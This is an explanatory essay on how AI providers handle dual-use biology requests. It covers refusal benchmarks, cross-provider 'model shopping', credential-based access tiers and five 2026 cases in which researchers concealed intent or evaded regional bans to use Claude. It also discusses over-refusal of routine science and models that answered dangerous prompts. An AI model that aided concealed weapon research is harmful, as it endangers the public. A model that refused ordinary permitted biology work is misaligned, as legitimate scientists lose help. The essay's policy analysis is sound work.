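These cases support monitoring how people use a model over time more than they support a wide safety margin. According to Anthropic's threat report, quoted by Common Dreams, skilled actors use biology's dual-use nature to maintain "plausible deniability", and the warning signs appear when someone reviews their requests together and in context. A classifier that judges one request at a time would have had trouble with such requests unless it blocked the whole subject. Blocking all of virology would have stopped these researchers and every other virologist from using Fable 5.

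### When another model answers

The anonymous biologist adds that Chinese models make restrictions on American ones largely pointless, since the restrictions would delay access to the same capabilities by less than a year. BioTIER gives this objection some support. Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if a model failed to refuse it in at least seven of ten attempts. By that standard, the least strict model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Only ten prompts were refused by all 52 models.

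Around 60% of the dangerous prompts got an answer from at least one of the four leading closed models that the team retested in July. Claude Opus 4.8 did not add to that total, because another of the four also answered every prompt it answered. Its refusals did not lower the total either, because a prompt still counted if any of the other three answered it.

Refusing may still achieve something, because another model's answer may not be as good. A refusal withholds only the difference between the model that refuses and the best one that answers, and BioTIER did not measure that difference. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months. That estimate concerns general capability, and the lead in practical virology could be longer or shorter. If the estimate is about right, a strict developer at the frontier mainly delays access to this help. People preparing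 defences could use those four months to make improvements such as better screening of DNA orders.

Scientists who are refused can also look elsewhere. When Opus 5.5 refused to answer Constantinides and Quick, they got several good answers elsewhere within half an hour. If other models are nearly as capable, a refusal prevents little harm and does little damage to science. Both effects grow as the refusing model becomes more capable than the others, so a company with a clear lead has the most reason to refuse carefully.

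A malicious user who moves to another provider can also escape detection. Anthropic could spot a pattern in the requests it blocked because they passed through its own service. Nobody can spot such a pattern when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A strict refusal may therefore send a skilled attacker to a slightly worse model and lose the chance to catch him, which is a bad tradeoff if the two models are nearly equal.

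The value of one company's refusals also depends on whether other companies refuse. If five equally capable models all answer a dangerous request, the first four companies to start refusing it achieve almost nothing, because an attacker can use the fifth model. The fifth company's refusal then removes the help altogether, but only because the other four already refuse. Marshall and colleagues use the term "model shopping" for an attacker's search for a model that will answer. They want developers to agree on a minimum set of topics that every model refuses, with the Catastrophe Avoidance tier as a starting point.

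A narrow shared minimum would do little to hinder science and would remove much of the competitive disadvantage for companies that refuse the listed requests. It would be hard to extend to open-weight models because anyone with the files can retrain them. If the standard's writers overlooked a topic, it would also go unprotected everywhere, so Marshall and colleagues recommend revising the list regularly and testing it in varied ways.

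## What changes when the system knows who is asking

A shared list of topics that every model refuses would not help a researcher whose question belongs in BioTIER's middle tier, which covers topics that only verified scientists should be able to ask about. To treat her differently from a stranger, a provider needs information that isn't in her question. Wybitul proposes getting it through access controls, which computer systems ordinarily use to restrict files to certain users.

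### How access controls would work

The provider would first have to prepare two things with the help of experts. It would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and decide for each category what a user must prove in order to see it. In Wybitul's illustration for pathogen biology, anyone can read basic knowledge, a moderate-risk category requires proof of identity, and a high-risk category requires a biosafety certificate. When a question arrives, the system goes through these steps:

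1. The model begins an answer, and a classifier checks whether the answer belongs to a restricted category.
2. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the credential for that category.
3. A user with the credential gets the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that names the verification required.

If the classifier is unsure, the system can instead let the model finish its answer, then log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

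Verifying who the user is makes the classifier's task easier, because it only has to recognize the subject, not infer the user's intent. A filter that cannot tell work on a toxin from work on an antitoxin would do less damage, since a verified antitoxin researcher would get past it. But the system checks identity only when the classifier flags an answer as sensitive, so if the classifier misses a hazard described in ordinary words, no check happens.

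Defining the categories could be difficult. Most official lists cover whole organisms or chemicals, whereas a chatbot supplies knowledge a piece at a time. Wybitul wants experts to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into components and judge how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent, because its schedules list the precursors of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of components that are essential to harmless research.

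Wybitul estimates that checking a person's identity costs less than $2 with existing commercial services, and expects the checks mainly to deter people and leave a record for investigators. For high-risk categories, he would rely on government certification that a person may handle dangerous pathogens. That seems sensible, since a scientist whom a government already trusts with a live virus can reasonably be trusted with advice about it.

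Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. A classifier like Anthropic's is the most practical way to detect the categories. Training a separate model for each group of users would be safer, because a model cannot reveal information it never learned, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul also sketches a design, not yet built, in which a model keeps each sensitive subject in its own module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever a module switched on, and anyone who kept the module off to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge in it.

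### Errors removed and errors moved

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask the same dual-use question, and two of them intend harm. A verification scheme admits 700 of the legitimate users and one of the malicious ones.

| Rule | Legitimate users refused | Malicious users answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 998 | 0 |
| Answer everyone | 0 | 2 |
| Answer verified users | 298 | 1 |

A provider that switched to the scheme from refusing everyone would remove 700 errors and add one, while a provider that switched from answering everyone would remove one error and add 298. In the second case, the scheme mostly shifts errors from the public to legitimate users who cannot get verified.

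If B is the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate user and H is the harm avoided by refusing a malicious one, then refusing everyone loses 998 × B, answering everyone loses 2 × H, and checking users loses 298 × B + H. Checking users is the best of the three only if H is between 298 and 700 times B. Below that range the provider should answer everyone, and above it the provider should refuse everyone. If the check had kept out both malicious users, it would have been better than refusing everyone however large H was.

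Admitting a larger number of honest scientists also helps. If 950 passed the check and still only one attacker did, the range would widen to between 48 and 950 times B.

Wybitul makes a similar distinction between the two starting points. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users can either get verified or accept the refusal. He thinks safety need not suffer, provided the checks deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. The example suggests that deterring that many may not be enough for the most dangerous subjects, where the harm from a single attacker who passes can outweigh the benefit to hundreds of scientists.

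An attacker who passed verification would not show up in the provider's error rates, because the policy is to answer verified users. The provider could therefore report no leakage even though its system had helped someone build a weapon.

Wybitul accepts that if a provider now answers freely, adding verification would inconvenience some users even if it worked perfectly, but he argues that in pathogen biology the inconvenience would be small. He searched a million conversations with Claude for words such as "virus" and estimated that 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens. Even a crude scheme that demanded verification for all of them would inconvenience few people. But that figure is an average over all uses of Claude, and nearly all of a virologist's questions about her work would require verification. She would have to pass the check only once, so her main concern would be whether she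 could pass it.

### The programmes so far

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public can use Fable 5.1, which hands questions about life-science research to one of the company's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for people and organisations the company has vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two ways to get Mythos 5.1, the Cyber Verification Program for security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology.

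Members of the life-science programme use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stay on. This could help them considerably. Anthropic had the model design proteins that attach to 12 targets, a common first step towards a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. The announcement gives no such figure for Opus 5, the model that would otherwise handle a biologist's question, so it's unclear how much a biologist gains by joining.

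Very few biologists can join yet. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and for now only a set of US organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that enrolment for scientists should open soon and that it is working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners, but its announcement doesn't list the criteria. The announcement mentions vetted individuals as well as organisations, but Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, offers further details only to people whose organisation may be eligible.

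OpenAI's scheme also works through institutions. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company can request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and how it plans to use the models. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks and continues to watch for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

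Neither company's page says how many applicants it has turned away or how often members still meet a refusal. The nearest thing to a result comes from Anthropic's programme for computer security. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers, and reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on a test of multistage cyber operations under the safeguards for two of them. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges:

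| User's status | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Not verified | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, while Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user is authorised to test, so most of the blocks in the middle row are presumably deliberate. The figures show that changing a user's status can turn a useless system into a capable one. They do not measure whether Anthropic gives that status to the right people, and no benchmark could.

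Access tiers would suit biology too. A group developing a vaccine needs help with virology but may have no use for advice on redesigning toxins, and a provider that gave the group access only to virology help would limit what a dishonest member could learn. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still stop even the security programme's Red Team members from using Claude for actions such as deploying ransomware.

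### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, makes it possible to test what a provider can learn about users it has not verified. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of its case studies concern biology. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, goes through these five as a virologist and quotes the report at length. By type, they were:

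| Work | Evidence beyond single messages |
|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research on a virus | A grant application from apparently civilian researchers, for work at a military research institute |
| Gain-of-function research on another virus | A detailed research plan, and signs that the group probably had samples of the virus |
| Research on genes that help a virus evade immune defences | A complete grant application describing access to high-containment laboratories |
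| Drug discovery using venom toxins | Information that the work belonged to a state-supported research programme |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Quarterly progress reports, and work on several related projects |

A user might mention a viral gene in a single request without saying that the question is for a grant application or where the research would take place.

Even so, the evidence did not establish what anyone intended. The venom project explicitly aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants, and governments fund a great deal of harmless science. The immune-evasion project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. A military institute is more worrying, but armies also do medical research to protect their soldiers. In the second gain-of-function case, the researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional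 context, and the company estimated that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rule on where people may use Claude. It could apply that rule without deciding whether the researchers were dangerous. The company says it erred on the side of caution in all five cases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. It described these as the most notable cases rather than typical ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

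Wain-Hobson goes further and concludes from the first case that such research can produce nothing useful, and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. That is too strong, since most members of the US advisory board thought in 2012 that similar work on bird flu might be useful. He may be right that they were mistaken, but a scientist who wrongly expects an experiment to be useful may do it without wanting to hurt anyone.

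He also asks why the researchers hid. They may have done so partly because Anthropic does not allow people in some countries to use Claude, so a researcher there has to hide something to use it, even for a harmless project. That does not explain why some of them also obscured the purpose of their work. The concealment is evidence against them, though weaker than it would be if they had been free to use the service openly.

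### How far evidence about an account can go

It may seem odd that a company could read a whole grant application and still not know what its author intended. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about dangerous viruses intends harm. A reviewer learns something about a user that is 50 times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones, and then something unrelated that is 20 times as common. The odds change like this:

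1 : 9,999 → 50 : 9,999 → 1,000 : 9,999

The probability of harmful intent rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and then to about 9%. This is a roughly 900-fold increase, but ten out of eleven people with the same record are still innocent. In practice the increase would often be smaller, because suspicious facts tend to occur together. For example, a military institute is more likely than a university to study dangerous viruses, so learning both facts raises the probability less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

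A 9% probability may still justify refusing to help with a dangerous virus, because the cost rule sets a much lower threshold when the possible harm is large. A ban is harder to justify than a refusal because the user loses help with everything, including harmless work. The regional rule gave Anthropic a further reason for its bans, but a provider dealing with a verified scientist in a permitted country would not have that reason.

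The five cases also show how much access depends on the kind of check. Anthropic's life-science programme currently admits only US organisations, and the users in these cases had got around restrictions on unsupported regions, so the programme would probably have kept all of them out because of their location. But if the researcher in the second gain-of-function case had held the same post in the United States, a credential check might well have let him in.

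Verification has one clear advantage over banning accounts afterwards, which is that it is harder to get around. In the first case, the operator regained access within days of losing it. A banned user can easily open another account but would struggle to find a second recognized institution to vouch for the same project.

### Trained insiders and borrowed credentials

A credential records what someone has done, such as completing a training course or joining an institute. It is weak evidence of what they will do next, and credential holders tend to be the people who could do the most with an answer. The expected harm from answering is the chance that the user is malicious multiplied by the harm the answer would add if they were. If verification cuts the share of malicious users to a tenth, but an answer adds 20 times as much harm when given to those who remain, the expected harm per answer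 doubles.

Trained users may gain less than that because they usually have colleagues to ask, but a trained user with a secret aim cannot ask them freely.

The better reply is that verification need not open everything. Both companies still block some requests from members, and OpenAI says its blocks cover weaponization. If nobody can get the most dangerous answers, an insider can do less damage, though still some. This is also why verified access cannot replace a narrow list of requests that a public system refuses from everyone.

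Users can also share credentials. In the immune-evasion case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Checking a name when the account was opened would not have revealed who was typing later. An institution helps more than an identity document here because it can control who logs in and discipline someone who lends out a password. The provider can also look for patterns of use that no single scientist could produce, but this means monitoring honest members too.

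### Who is left outside

The existing schemes favour scientists at large, well-connected institutions. Some American biologists may soon be able to enrol with Anthropic, and some institutions can ask their OpenAI account representative for access. The OpenAI subscriber who considered cancelling over refusals of routine biology would need the backing of an eligible institution. Help Net Security reports that in computer security, individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can join Anthropic's defensive tier, but not its tier for simulated attacks.

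Most students lose little, because they mainly ask textbook questions. Independent researchers lose more, as do scientists in countries where the programmes do not operate. The researcher who wanted help with a Lassa fever vaccine for Nigeria, for example, might have gained more from a good answer than a virologist in Boston would. Verification is hardest to get in some of the places where B in the cost rule is largest.

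Andrew Weber, who oversaw US nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes as an assistant secretary of defense, would restrict AI tools capable of this level of biological research to trusted researchers. He told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), that it was "imperative" to deny the tools to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea, because those states continue to develop prohibited weapons. A rule based on countries is simple to apply and does not require anyone to judge a researcher's intent. But it also turns away every scientist in those countries who is working on a vaccine, and sends some of them to open-weight models that nobody monitors.

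Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities to recognize local credentials, and approve people by hand until such arrangements exist. The board's 2012 plan to restrict the bird flu details to scientists who needed them failed partly because nobody set up an international channel for sharing them. Anthropic and the US government have begun to build such a channel for American users, but the international part has yet to be built.

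### What monitoring costs scientists

Evidence from many messages is useful only if somebody keeps and examines the messages. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks, and recommends tools that let a provider study aggregate use without exposing individuals. Such tools would help with audits and policy, but less with the five cases, where the evidence lay in the details of particular projects.

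Those details can be valuable, since a rival who saw them could reach the same results first. Scientists put unpublished hypotheses and draft grant applications into these systems, and Anthropic's investigators learned about several of the projects from such documents. Anthropic is itself moving into the field. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that the company has built a laboratory and intends to run drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Nothing suggests that Anthropic uses customers' research in this way, but a small biotechnology company might reasonably hesitate to give its plans to a possible competitor.

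A false alarm could also have consequences for a scientist outside the chatbot. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities where appropriate. Most people would want this if someone were making a weapon, but a researcher with an unusual, legal project might have to explain it to an intelligence agency.

Wain-Hobson writes that anyone who will not identify themselves openly to an AI provider should lose access, since virologists have always signed their papers and grant proposals. He has a point about trust between scientists. But a virologist signs a paper when she is ready for others to read it, and she may ask a chatbot about an idea months earlier, when it is half-formed and probably wrong. Keeping a record of everything she asks also demands more of her than requiring her name.

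Anthropic plans to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers in phases from this autumn. Customers will store the records on cloud infrastructure they control, Anthropic's automated safeguards will check for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. This should reassure a drug company that wants to keep its research private. It would be less reassuring if the institution itself were running the dangerous project, because its own employees would be reviewing the warning signs.
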